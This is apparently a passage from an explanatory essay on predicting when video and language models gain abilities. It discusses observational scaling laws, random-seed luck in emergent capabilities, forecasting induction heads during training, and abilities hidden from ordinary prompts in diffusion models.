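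Snell and colleagues tested only language models. The experiment that fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on growing numbers of puzzle clips did part of what a video version would need, because it varied the amount of training data. But it started from the same finished model every time, so the results can't show how the effect of fine-tuning changes with the strength of the starting model. It also used far more data than Snell and colleagues found most useful. A developer with early snapshots of a video model could run the full test on a single puzzle type with a few hundred clips.

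### Comparing many public models

A forecaster can use existing models instead of training a ladder of new ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on standard tests. They found that one underlying factor, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors accounted for about 97%.

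Within each family, this general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability ≈ θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the underlying numbers to the harder task. With this method, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves so that others could check them against later models.

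The method compares models that had different training after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to research showing that such training can produce large differences between models with similar compute. It also cites evidence that training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is. Both problems exist for video, where some developers already train their models on synthetic puzzles.

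*WoW* (2025), a study of video models for robotics, plotted the scores of six models on one benchmark and found that they tended to rise with the amount of training data. But the models with more data also tended to have newer designs, and six models aren't enough to separate the two effects. Repeating Ruan and colleagues' analysis for video would require testing dozens of models on the same benchmarks with their prompt rewriters turned off. But most video benchmarks cover only about half a dozen models, and different benchmarks cover different models.

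### Random seeds and the luck of a training run

All these methods assume that a model's design, dataset and amount of compute determine its level of ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that this assumption can be false. They trained small transformers hundreds of times on the same task, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

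At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, so the scoring rule can't explain it.

Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) of seeing only the large model succeed, which would suggest a threshold between the medium and large sizes. A second developer who does the same has an equal chance of seeing both the medium and large models succeed after the small one fails, which would suggest a threshold between small and medium. Both would be reporting real abilities, but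 neither would have found a fixed amount of compute at which the ability appears.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layer with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some versions never learned to answer in the required format, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size learned the format with every seed. Resetting one layer only approximates full retraining, which would have been too expensive, and nobody knows how much chance matters for a large video model. Chance might explain some odd results in small experiments, such as the cube model with 120 million parameters doing worse than the one with 70 million.

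One response is to forecast each run separately while it is in progress. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does this for induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An internal warning sign appeared about 84% of the way through the training needed to develop them, so if the sign appears at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,900. In two tests with forecasts fixed in advance, the predicted range contained the actual step in 10 of 10 runs in one test and 9 of 10 in the other. A forecast based on loss was just as accurate but typically gave 50 steps of warning instead of 975. Even the longer warning comes late, and someone has to know which internal sign to watch for.

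### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A forecast also needs a clear definition of when a model has an ability, which can be hard to give even for tiny image generators. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. In some of the five training runs, the model could draw them almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps. In the others, it never learned to draw them from an ordinary prompt.

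The researchers then tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle. In one, they added the pattern for "blue" directly to the network's internal activity. In the other, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than the model had seen in training. Both methods worked in all five runs, from about step 6,000. So in some runs the model had the ability about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts could produce the circle, and in others ordinary prompts never produced it. Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the model acquired the ability.

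Most of the later training seems to have taught the model to connect the prompt with an ability it already had. When the researchers put the finished network's prompt-processing part into earlier snapshots, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other methods.

The gap was even larger for photographs of faces. After 2 million steps, the model still couldn't follow an ordinary request for a woman with a hat, a combination missing from its training data, but changing its internal activity produced such pictures from about step 500,000. In another test, removing the colour from half the captions for one type of object also widened the gap. With an exaggerated prompt, the model could draw the missing combination perfectly after about 1,000 steps, but with ordinary prompts, three of five runs still failed after 2,000.

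These are small models with simple concepts, and the researchers offer their wider claim about generative models as a hypothesis. But web captions leave out a lot, so large video models may well have such abilities. Prompt wording had a large effect on Veo 3, and Sand.ai found that fine-tuning for visual appeal made MAGI-2's reasoning harder to trigger.

If so, a series of increasingly large models tested with ordinary prompts can score zero at sizes where the ability already exists. A better prompt rewriter might then make the ability appear without extra compute, and the developer could mistake this for an effect of scale. Fine-tuning may reveal some hidden abilities, but Snell and colleagues don't know whether it brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. Fine-tuning can also destroy abilities. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, fine-tuning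 on a missing combination sometimes made the model forget shapes and colours it had already learned.

### Public predictions about video models

Public predictions about video models have mostly been too vague to test these methods. The improvement that Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles expected in 2024 has happened, while the Veo 3 researchers' prediction of general-purpose vision models is still open. Yann LeCun predicted that generating pixels would fail. None of these predictions included a test, a score or an amount of compute.

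The cube forecasts of Guo and colleagues do include numbers, and another laboratory could check the more optimistic one for frame accuracy fairly cheaply.

A developer could make a similar forecast for a general video model before starting a training run ten times larger. For example, it might predict that the new model will solve between 40% and 60% of 200 new mazes on the first attempt, with fixed prompts and no rewriter. If the developer published the forecast and the smaller models' results before the run, outsiders could judge the forecast afterwards. An accurate forecast would show that the ability was predictable, even if it looked surprising in a demonstration.
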